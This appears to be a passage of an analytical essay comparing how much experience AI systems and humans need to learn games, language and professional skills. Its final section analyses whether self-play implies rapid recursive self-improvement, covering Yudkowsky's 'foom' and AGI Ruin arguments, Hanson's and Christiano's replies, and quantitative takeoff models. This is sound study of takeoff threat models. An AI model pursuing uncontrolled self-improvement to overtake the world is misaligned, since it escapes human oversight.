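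AlphaGo Zero's early games show how much the threshold can matter. After three hours of training and about 200,000 games, AlphaGo Zero still concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. A person reaches that stage within perhaps ten games, which would make R about 20,000. If a top professional has played 20,000 games, R would be only about 120 at the level of AlphaGo Lee. People's advantage in the number of games needed is therefore largest at the start, when general knowledge about boards, opponents and territory helps most.

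### Should search positions count?

The positions AlphaZero searches resemble the imagined practice of the Atari programs, but AlphaZero is given the exact rules of its game, while the Atari programs rely on a learned, imperfect model. Every position AlphaZero searches can therefore be reached from the one on the board, though it may evaluate that position wrongly.

This makes it hard to separate AlphaZero's real experience from its imagined experience. The 19 million games also took place inside the simulator, with no outside opponent. If we excluded everything that happened there, we would have to say that AlphaZero learned chess from the rules without playing a single game, which is an absurd description of how it learns.

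The games should count as experience because AlphaZero plays them to the end and learns from who won. The search positions are closer to a person's thinking during a game, which we don't normally add to the number of games they have played. But the search also contributes to learning, because each stored position includes the result of 800 simulations, which gives AlphaZero much more information than the winner alone would. A fair report would list the 19 million games as experience and, next to them, the 1.4 trillion search positions as internal work.

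### One pupil or a whole tradition

Chess masters use books, coaches and databases to learn what earlier players worked out. Silver and colleagues note that people built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years and millions of games. AlphaGo Zero started with none of this knowledge, yet it found several standard corner sequences for itself and later preferred new ones.

DeepMind's phrase about thousands of years therefore compares the program with a civilisation rather than a pupil. This is reasonable if the question is how long it takes to work out Go from the rules alone. It also changes the ratio of the two sides' experience, because both then need millions of games. But a person can become a professional while young, and the number of games one person needs is a better guide to how efficiently a person learns.

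The AlphaGo Zero researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert moves from human games. Learning from human games in this way gave the network a head start, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours.

Self-taught programs also learn in a different order than people. Beginners at Go learn early about ladders, chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture a line of stones across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. One diagram can explain a ladder to a beginner, but a program that learns from results needs many games to learn why a chase that starts in one corner depends on a stone in the opposite one.

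### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder to learn by self-play than board games because players can't see the whole map, they act in real time, and the benefit of a decision may not appear until many minutes later.

OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. OpenAI reported that the system had trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that training used 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the agents received the state of the game as numbers rather than from a screen. Both the program and the game changed many times during the ten months. When OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch with the final design, it produced a stronger team in two months.

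For AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, two very different totals are in circulation. DeepMind's own figure was up to 200 years of play per agent. This describes the version that beat two professionals in December 2018. A later version reached Grandmaster, the top rank, after training for 44 days in a league of 12 agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. Its total follows from the training settings:

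12 agents × 25,000 new steps per second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

The published rate is about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, but the agents used each step twice, so only half the steps were new. Each agent's share is about 1,100 years, already more than five times the 200-year figure.

Before self-play, the agents learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, the recordings add 18 years of play. That is little compared with the self-play, but a person who had watched that much StarCraft would probably not be considered a beginner.

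The table compares both programs with a professional assumed to have practised for 10,000 hours over seven years. The rough estimate of AlphaStar's compute, 2 × 10^23 FLOP for the league, assumes that the chips ran at a third of their top speed.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar, one agent | AlphaStar, whole league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 months | 44 days | 44 days |
| Play, including human recordings | 45,000 years | 1,100 years | 13,300 years |
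| R for calendar time | 1/8 | 1/58 | 1/58 |
| R for experience | 39,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| R for compute | 1.9 | 0.5 | 6 |

As with chess, these programs learn in less calendar time than people but need much more experience. Their lead in calendar time is far smaller than AlphaZero's, partly because these games take much longer to simulate.

It is fairer to compare a professional player with a single AlphaStar agent than with the whole league, because we don't add sparring partners' practice hours to the professional's own. The training cost should still include the whole league, because the agent would have been weaker without those opponents.

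### Would a larger network help?

These programs' networks were small compared with a brain, and larger networks generally need less experience. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, estimated how much size alone could help. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training, so they measured an agent's performance, I, as the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach its score. They found that:

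I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec/E)^αE

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. As in the Chinchilla law, the first term is zero for an infinitely large network, and the rest of the formula gives how well an agent could do with a given amount of experience.

For a one-against-one version of Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues considered what such a network would achieve after 5 billion interactions. They guessed that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well, so people would still learn with 100 to 1,000 times less experience. (These figures fit a rate of about 30 interactions a second, at which 5 billion take 46,000 hours.)

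The gap was larger in StarPilot, a simple shooting game. With the game slowed to three frames a second, a person scored about 20 after a few rounds. The infinitely large network would need 18 million interactions to reach that score, about 10,000 times as many as the person. It would still need half as much experience as the largest trained network to perform equally well.

Hilton and colleagues don't consider the StarPilot comparison fair, because much of the difficulty for the network is learning to see, which people can already do. Dota 2 may be fairer because the agents receive the positions of characters and objects directly, but people still bring many useful intuitions to the game. The estimate of human hours is crude, and the researchers don't trust conclusions that depend on the exact constants. They also expect pretrained networks to narrow the gap.

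The Dota 2 agents also used each interaction only once. An algorithm that replayed its experience, as the Atari programs do, might do much better with the same amount of play. The result is good evidence that size alone wouldn't have closed the gap for this kind of training, but it doesn't set a limit for reinforcement learning in general.

### How KataGo changed the numbers

The ratios also depend on which program is measured and when it was built. In 2019, David Wu introduced KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. He compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's method, which had trained on about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, a 50-fold reduction in compute by Wu's calculation.

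One of Wu's improvements was to have the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end of a game, as well as who would win. The network learns more from each game this way, because the ownership of 361 points gives much more information than the winner alone about which parts of a long game went well. Wu also searched deeply on only some moves and played the rest quickly, which produced more finished games for the same compute.

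KataGo played about 4.2 million games, compared with roughly 20 million for ELF OpenGo, so its experience fell only about fivefold while its compute fell 50-fold. Against a professional with 20,000 games, R for experience would fall from 1,000 to 210, still far above 1. KataGo trained for 19 days, longer than ELF OpenGo's two weeks or AlphaZero's 34 hours, because Wu had so few chips. Someone who compared only training times would wrongly conclude that Go programs had become worse at learning.

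### What "superhuman" meant

In all of these comparisons, the count stops when a program beats a champion or another strong program. That is a sensible threshold for skill in ordinary matches, but reaching it doesn't show that the program plays well against every opponent.

Researchers later trained programs solely to beat KataGo. By steering games into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged, these programs won most of their games against versions of it that were stronger than any human professional, although ordinary amateurs could beat the programs themselves. People who studied the programs' method could also beat KataGo without help from a computer during the game.

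Millions of self-play games had not prepared KataGo for these positions, probably because two copies of the same program rarely led each other into them. AlphaStar's league was partly designed to avoid this problem by having some agents practise exploiting the others. A human champion can also have blind spots, but we know less about how many because opponents can't train against a copy of the champion millions of times.

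If the threshold were "no weaker player can reliably win", the count for KataGo would have to continue past the point where it became superhuman in normal play, and nobody knows how much further. Its developers added the unusual positions to its training, which made the original attack much less effective. Researchers then trained new opponents that could beat the updated program.

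## Auditing the claim that language models learn slower than children

Language models are known for needing a lot of text to learn. The usual comparison with people divides the size of a model's training text by an estimate of how many words a person hears and reads.

### A million times as many words

Dwarkesh assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives this total by the age of 18:

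2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He rounds this to 200 million. He puts the training text of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold. He treats a word and a token as the same thing, which slightly favours people, whereas the table counts a token as three quarters of a word.

| Training tokens | Words | Divided by 200 million |
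|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 37,500 |
| 40 trillion | 30 trillion | 150,000 |
| 100 trillion | 75 trillion | 375,000 |
| 300 trillion | 225 trillion | 1.1 million |

The ratio reaches a million only at about 270 trillion training tokens. Meta reported 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3. Those models' training data contained about 56,000 to 150,000 times as many words as Dwarkesh's 18-year-old has encountered. Companies that keep their totals secret may use more.

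The number of words a person takes in is uncertain too. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated an upper and a lower bound. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or around 200 million by age 20, and reading two or three books a week could double that to 400 million. A child who hears very little language gets about 100,000 words a month, or roughly 30 million by age 20. Dwarkesh's 2,000 words an hour is almost exactly the upper rate for speech.

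A model trained on 40 trillion tokens gets about 75,000 times as much language as a person with the most talkative and bookish upbringing, and a million times as much as a person with the quietest. So the million-fold figure can be right for an ordinary training run, but only if the person has heard unusually little.

Frank put the data gap between people and language models at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. His comparison used older models such as GPT-3, whose text collection held about 500 billion tokens (the training run used 300 billion), and Chinchilla, with about a trillion. Training sets have since grown many times over because developers had more text and more chips, while children hear as much as they always did. The ratio therefore rose even if the learning algorithms got no worse at using text.

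### The 92,000-year claim

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics claimed in a 2025 press release, *Brains over Bots*, that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The release was for *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes a framework for explaining how children build up a language from what they hear. The release gives no calculation for the figure, but we can work out which assumptions would produce it.

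The number of years is the number of words the model was trained on divided by the number a person takes in each year. The table uses Frank's two rates for speech and, for comparison, the rate of someone who reads 250 words a minute, 24 hours a day.

| Text the model read | 1.2 million words a year | 12 million words a year | Reading nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 billion words (GPT-3's training run) | 190,000 years | 19,000 years | 1,700 years |
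| 1 trillion words | 830,000 years | 83,000 years | 7,600 years |
| 30 trillion words | 25 million years | 2.5 million years | 230,000 years |

A trillion words at the upper rate comes closest to the 92,000-year figure, and 1.1 trillion would match it. Brenden Lake, a psychologist and data scientist then at New York University, gave a similar figure of about 100,000 years in Washington Square News (2024), for models trained on trillions of words. The 92,000-year figure is therefore reasonable for a model from around 2022, but it is too low by a factor of nearly 30 for a model trained on 40 trillion tokens.

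The word "rate" is also misleading here, because the claim is about the amount of experience, converted into years at the speed at which a child hears speech. In calendar time, a language model learns most of what it knows faster than a child would, but a reader could easily take the claim to mean the opposite.

### What children see

Children also see, touch and hear things while people talk to them. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a four-year-old has received. He assumed two million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, over 16,000 waking hours:

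2 million × 10 bytes × 16,000 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

That is about 1,150 terabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second for each fibre looks too high. In 2006, Koch and colleagues recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres, or about 10 bits a second per fibre. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so a second eye might add only 20% new information. The table applies both estimates to a 12-year-old who has been awake for about 200 million seconds, and compares them with 40 trillion tokens of text.

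| | LeCun's assumptions | Retinal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second, both eyes | 160 million | 12 million |
| Total by age 12 | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Divided by the text as stored (80 terabytes) | 50 | 4 |
| Divided by the information in the text (20 terabytes) | 200 | 15 |

The last row accounts for how easily text compresses. A token has about four characters, and a good predictor needs only about one bit per character, so a token carries closer to 4 bits of information than 16. The last row is the better comparison because the retina also compresses visual input before sending it to the brain. On that basis, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much information as a large training set contains, and R for experience is 1/15 instead of 150,000 or more.

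This number is a weak basis for comparison, because a child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives billions of bits and learns very little from most of them. Estimates of sensory data in tokens vary widely depending on how people allow for this redundancy. Dwarkesh puts everything a person senses by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits a token, the retinal estimate comes to 600 trillion tokens by age 12. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* gives about 159 petabytes by age 30, or nearly 32,000 trillion tokens, which its author calls a high estimate. The highest estimate is more than 100,000 times the lowest.

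Dwarkesh doesn't think the sensory data explains much, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes makes the same point about people born deafblind. He roughly estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, so if the amount mattered, blindness from birth should severely impair learning in general. He also argues that anyone who counts a child's vision should count the images in a model's training data.

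This objection to counting bits seems right, but it doesn't show that the senses contribute little to learning language. A blind child still holds the cup that someone is talking about, hears it land on the floor and notices how people react. Those experiences may provide a large share of the information that is useful for learning language, even if they account for a tiny share of the bits.

Blind people also learn about the visible world from what others tell them. Lupyan et al. (2026) ask whether language contributes more to human intelligence than many cognitive scientists have assumed, given how well it trains neural networks. If so, language could make up for much of what a blind person doesn't see. But this makes words a more important source of knowledge, and the model gets far more words than a person does.

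Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is less convincing, because he gives no estimate for signed conversation, and someone who grew up in a signing family may have taken in as much language as anyone else.

### Giving a model a child's share of words

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model on no more language than a child gets. The best-known attempt is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest begun in 2023 in which entrants train a language model on either 100 million or 10 million words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes these sets as closer to what a child hears by age 13.

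Small models do surprisingly well on tests of grammar. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* reports that the best ones come close to human grammatical competence after training on about as many words as children hear. The organisers of the first BabyLM contest found that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. *Child-Directed Speech Facilitates Semantic Role Learning* shows that BabyBERTa, a small model trained on child-scale text, can also identify who did what to whom in a sentence without any built-in grammar.

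Grammar tests typically show the model two sentences, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. This is much easier than holding a conversation. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that even the most impressive BabyLM entries couldn't produce and understand basic questions, which children manage by age two.

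*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an interview in which Frank said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words," he said, "you get a nonsense generator". GPT-2 is a 2019 design that nobody tuned for small amounts of text, so a newer one would do better. Even so, the results are consistent with each other. R for experience may be close to 1 if the threshold is telling good sentences from bad ones, but it is undefined if the threshold is asking for a drink and understanding the answer, because the small models hadn't reached that.

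The early contests also limited the size of the training set but not how often a model could go through it. A model could read its 10 million words 100 times, while a child hears most sentences once. In the 2024 contest, the organisers found a strong relationship between the compute an entry used and its score, so some of the apparent efficiency with words came from extra computation, as it did for the Atari programs. In 2025, they capped training at ten passes.

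That contest also had a track for models that learned from images and text together, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' own baselines. This is some evidence against the idea that pictures are the main thing missing from text, although the pictures in such collections are very unlike what a toddler sees. Many entrants in the first contest tried presenting easy material before hard material, and this mostly didn't help either.

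The training text could be part of the problem. Frank worries that even an ideal learner might fail without coherent conversation about the here and now. The main archive of such conversation, CHILDES, has about five million words of North American English, which is at most a year of a child's input. One way around the shortage is TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a large language model. Small models trained on it write surprisingly well. But the large model was itself trained on an enormous amount of text, so a small model trained on its stories benefits from text that the small model's word count leaves out.

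### A year and a half of one child's life

A few experiments use recordings of children. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a model on video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. PsyPost describes the data as 61 hours of video, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model learned which words and images tend to occur together. The researchers tested whether it could match a word to the right picture out of four.

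The model trained on the child's recordings was right 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. According to Portside, this was about as good as a similar model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, more than 10,000 times the number of utterances in the child's recordings. The comparison favours the model trained on the child's recordings, because it was tested on objects from the home where they were made, and the other model had never seen that home.

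The recordings contained about 250,000 words. At Frank's upper rate, a child hears that many in about a week. The model therefore learned some words from very little speech, though it could go over the recordings repeatedly. It did poorly on "knife", and it confused "hand" with "sand" because most of the pictures paired with "hand" came from the beach. Lake said that it didn't have the vocabulary or the word-learning ability of a typical two-year-old. The researcher Evan Kidd seems right to say, in Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, that results like this are existence proofs, which show that children might learn words this way but not that they do.

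### Training on almost everything a child heard

*The Richness of Experience* (Princeton University researchers Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) uses far more complete recordings. The researchers put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day during each child's first 1,000 days. They have analysed eight of the children so far, with 6 to 27 million words for each child.

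For each child, they trained a separate agent from random weights. It worked like this:

1. An encoder listened to the speech and learned to sort it into 20-millisecond units of sound, with 512 possible labels. Nobody told it what the sounds of English are.
2. A decoder learned to predict the next unit from the ones before it.
3. When the decoder could confidently predict a run of units, the agent stored that run in a dictionary. The researchers counted a word as learned after 15 correct predictions in different contexts.
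4. At the end of each simulated day, the agent replayed speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones. Then it went on to the next day, in the order in which the child had lived them.

The agent for one child, given the pseudonym Coral, could distinguish 38 of the 39 sounds of English by about 15 months of simulated age. It later learned nearly all of the 649 common words on a standard checklist that parents fill in, at about the same pace as Coral. Across the eight children, the agents reached vocabulary milestones an average of 22 days before or after the child did. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that *Science* published the study in November 2026 and that the researchers plan to add gestures and facial expressions.

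The agents and children reached the halfway point at similar ages, which at first sight puts R for experience at about 1. The similarity is not very surprising, because the researchers used each child's progress to set up that child's agent. They chose how often the agent updated its weights from the age at which the child understood 50 words, and when the decoder should start learning quickly from the age at which the child knew half the checklist. They also picked the amount of replay that gave the best match. The steepness of the learning curve, which they set less directly, matched only partly, since the agents started late and then caught up.

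The agents also had an easier and narrower task. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the recordings and had a speech program read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, without background noise or people talking over each other. The agents had no visual input, so an agent that had "learned" the word "ball" could predict its sounds but had not learned what a ball is. The parents, by contrast, reported which words their children understood. The study covers only sounds and words, whereas children of that age are also starting to learn grammar.

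The results that don't depend on the fitting are more informative. A randomly initialised network can learn the sounds and words of English from one household's speech, which is evidence that this part of language doesn't require inborn knowledge of English-like sounds. But Coral's agent struggled to learn words with one to five passes through each day's speech, and needed 25 to 30 to do well. So to do well, it heard as much speech as the child but processed it at least 25 times. Children may replay some of their day during sleep, but nobody knows how much.

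The agent also learned poorly from less speech. Given 30% of Coral's daily speech, at most about 2.6 hours a day, it learned only 80 of the 649 words. At the speech rates recorded in these homes, that is still 7,000 to 10,000 words a day, two or three times what a child hears at Frank's lower bound. Frank notes that children who hear so little can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Those children may have small vocabularies at two, and different settings might have helped the agent, but the comparison suggests that children can learn from less speech than the agent needed.

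The agent was far ahead on elapsed time and computation. Its 30 months of simulated life took 42 hours on a single H100 chip, which is about 520 times faster than real time. If the chip did 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the training took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 8 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 months, or 1,300 times as much, though a child also learns to walk, eat and recognise its family in that time.

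### What counts as learning language

A frontier model that has read 30 trillion words can do much that no child can, such as write in dozens of languages, fix a computer program and explain a tax rule. The headline ratios count all the text used to learn these skills as if the model had needed it to learn to talk. As with Waymo's miles, the count should stop when the model reaches the child's level.

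GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web pages, or about 7 billion words, and it could write fluent paragraphs. A toddler who produces sentences has heard 10 to 30 million words. R for producing fluent sentences is therefore at most about 230 to 700, not counting GPT-2's repeated passes through its text. That gap is large, but hundreds of times smaller than the headline figure. The threshold favors the toddler because GPT-2's sentences were longer and more complicated, but it also favors GPT-2 because a toddler's sentences usually refer to something that is there.

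We could also compare the model with a group of people who together know as much as it does. Suppose it took a thousand people with different languages and professions to match a frontier model's knowledge. They would have taken in 200 billion words, and the model's 30 trillion is 150 times that. This ratio is only an illustration, because the thousand is a guess and much of what those people heard was the same everyday talk. It also leaves out the things that all thousand people can do and the model can't.

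By both calculations, people still need less experience than models. The Chinchilla law implies that a larger network alone wouldn't close the gap, and evolution gave people a head start that is hard to convert into an equivalent number of words. Frank mentions three possible explanations, which could all be partly right: inborn knowledge, sensory experience, and conversation with adults who adjust what they say to children. He also suspects that some of the gap comes from testing, because researchers often give models complicated reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help.

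### Learning a language from one book

Pretraining happens once, and a trained model may need far less data to learn one more thing, especially in context.

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a test called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). It uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the internet. The model receives a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then must translate new sentences. Tanzer studied the same materials and took the same test.

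The scores measure how closely a translation matches the correct one, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Tanzer | 51.6 | 57.0 |

The models of the time could take only parts of the book as input. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole book and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer had, but still did worse than he had when translating from Kalamang.

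This is one of the fairest comparisons available for language. Both learners already knew English and a good deal about how languages work, neither knew Kalamang, and both had the same few hundred thousand tokens of material. Like Atari 100k, the test doesn't give an exact R, but it rules out ratios near those for pretraining. But the human baseline is only one person with a background in linguistics, and most people would get less out of a 500-page grammar.

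The models also probably didn't learn from the grammar the way Tanzer did. Seth Aycock and colleagues later removed different parts of the book and found that nearly all the benefit came from its translated example sentences, and almost none from its explanations of grammar. They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the example sentences and got results comparable to a large model with the book in its input. So training that changes the weights can work with very little data when the model already does a similar task.

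### The price of one more skill

Developers do seem to need a lot of data to teach models many professional skills, which is why they hire so many experts. Dwarkesh points to job adverts from Mercor and Surge, which supply these experts. The two companies look for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to produce market research. The experts also explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. This industry earns billions of dollars a year.

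He argues that reinforcement learning can't do without these people because it only strengthens answers the model already gives occasionally. If the model never produces a good securities filing, there is nothing to reward. The model first learns from the experts' examples until it sometimes succeeds, and then improves through practice.

Suppose 300 experts each write 100 practice tasks and the model attempts every task 500 times, for a total of 30,000 tasks and 15 million attempts. If a trainee learns the same job from 200 tasks and attempts each one twice, R is 150 when counted in tasks and 37,500 when counted in attempts. The tasks matter more for cost because people have to write them, while the attempts mostly use computing time.

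Robots show a similar gap. Dwarkesh says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one. But the person only has to learn the controls, because they have been picking up objects since they were a baby.

Dwarkesh's evidence shows what companies buy, which may be much more than a model needs to match a new employee. A company that sells one model to thousands of law firms wants it to handle rare cases and every firm's house style, and may keep paying for examples long after the model has passed the level of a trainee. Human trainees also get help that nobody records, such as a colleague's answer to a quick question. To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to give a model and a group of trainees the same tasks and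 feedback, and count only what each used before its work was good enough to send to a client.

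## Does self-play show that AI could improve itself quickly?

People also cite the speed of self-play in a larger dispute over recursive improvement. This is a process where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. If AI systems learned to do research as quickly as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, the takeoff, AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might last only weeks.

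### Centuries of Go in three days

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated "foom" since 2008. In this scenario, one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance through knowledge and specialised components that many companies build up and sell to each other. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's view, because one laboratory had built it from a simple design and it played better without using anything people had learned about Go.

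Yudkowsky also pointed out that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any professional, without any self-improvement. He accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he argued that people had the same closed system, and that "humans take centuries to do 3 days of AI learning". In his view, anyone who still expected slow progress had to assume that the wider world contains facts that are very hard to learn, however fast the learner thinks. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if it were false.

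In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that nobody should expect AI to stall at human level once people have nothing left to teach it, because AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play. This argument is stronger than comparing three days of self-play with centuries of human play, which sets one program against a whole tradition, and it would hold even if AlphaZero had needed a year.

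### Hanson's and Christiano's replies

Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at many tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. But people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is most of the difficulty. AlphaGo Zero is therefore little evidence that finding one last missing tool would let its owner overtake the world. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind.

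Language models have since weakened part of this reply. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple, standard design and a lot of compute to beat more specialised programs. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models could do many different tasks. Hanson's doubts about a single winner have held up better, since several companies have built models of similar ability.

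Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. The takeoff he expected was still very fast by historical standards, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the economy. Likewise, he argued, AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it.

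Christiano accepted that a system can go from useless to excellent within days of training, but considered this almost irrelevant to takeoff. He thought the relevant measure was how much better the finished system is than the best one developers could have trained six months earlier.

This answers the argument from AlphaGo Zero's three days of training well. AlphaGo Zero began as a hopeless player, but another program had already beaten Lee Sedol the year before. The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's two-year figure, which compares finished programs. Christiano's argument also assumes that developers will find and use the slightly worse version first. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the jump in general ability from other primates to humans. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies are trying to build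 useful systems at every stage.

### Where AI research differs from Go

| | Self-play in Go | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Exact simulator, games last seconds or minutes | Experiments need real chips and take minutes to months |
| Score | Win or loss | Often noisy, disputed or missing |
| Skill | One game | Coding, choosing questions, designing tests, judging results |
| Difficulty | The opponent is always evenly matched | The easiest improvements tend to go first |
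| Learning method | Fixed during training | One of the things to improve |

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the AI systems furthest ahead of people, such as AlphaGo, trained entirely within one domain. He doesn't consider AI research a closed system whose results are simple to check. Parts of it are, such as making a program run faster on the same chips, but he doesn't think those parts are the main thing holding research back.

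The NanoGPT speedrun is about as close as AI research gets to a board game. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible, and the record runs take less than two minutes. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gave agents this task in 2026. Training times vary by chance, so contestants have to average many runs to confirm an improvement. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. METR notes that developers of the largest models may not know whether a new pretraining method works until they have spent millions of dollars on compute.

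Even a precise score can measure the wrong thing. An agent that saw only pretraining loss would have judged the Claude models described earlier to be equally good, because their losses were almost the same, even though their capabilities differed.

The objection that Go is a narrow task is weaker today than it was in 2017. Language models already write code, read papers and analyse data, so an AI system doing research wouldn't have to learn each of these skills from scratch.

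### Improving at a task or improving at learning

AlphaZero's moves improved during training because its weights changed, but the rules for changing the weights stayed fixed. Improvements to the learning method came from people. For example, David Wu's changes allowed KataGo to reach the strength of an earlier program with a fiftieth of the compute.

The hours of self-play therefore measure how long a good learning method takes to run. The speed of recursive improvement depends more on how long it takes to find a better method, and on whether each discovery makes the next one come sooner.

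Economists' models of research suggest a way to express this. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. (This r is unrelated to the ratio R.) Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Then:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(β(1 − r))

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take twice as long for the same number of researchers. With that value, and a first doubling that takes one year, the results are:

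| r | First four doublings (years) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Progress speeds up |

In the last row, the times add up to 3.4 years, however many doublings follow. Real research can't produce infinitely many improvements in 3.4 years, so the model must fail at some point, but it shows why people argue about whether r is above 1. AlphaZero's training can't settle that question, because none of it went into improving AlphaZero's own method.

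### How much shorter a research cycle could get

Suppose a researcher spends ten days thinking and writing code, then waits ten days for an experiment to finish. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster does the first part in 2.4 hours. The experiment still takes ten days, so the cycle shrinks from 20 days to 10.1, and research goes about twice as fast. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

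Here e is the experiments' share of the original cycle and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Even instant thinking can't raise the speed-up above 1/e, which is 2 in this example. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

A better researcher might also need fewer experiments, by predicting which ones will fail or by learning more from each. If it needs one kth as many, e/k replaces the first e in the formula. The table gives the speed-up when thinking becomes 100 times faster. (All the inputs are invented.)

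| Experiments' share of the cycle | Same number of experiments | Half as many | A tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 17 | 53 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 7.5 | 31 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 18 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |

When experiments take half of a research cycle, thinking 100 times faster only makes research twice as fast. Cutting the number of experiments to a tenth then makes it another nine times faster. An AI researcher's judgement about what to test could therefore matter much more than how fast it thinks.

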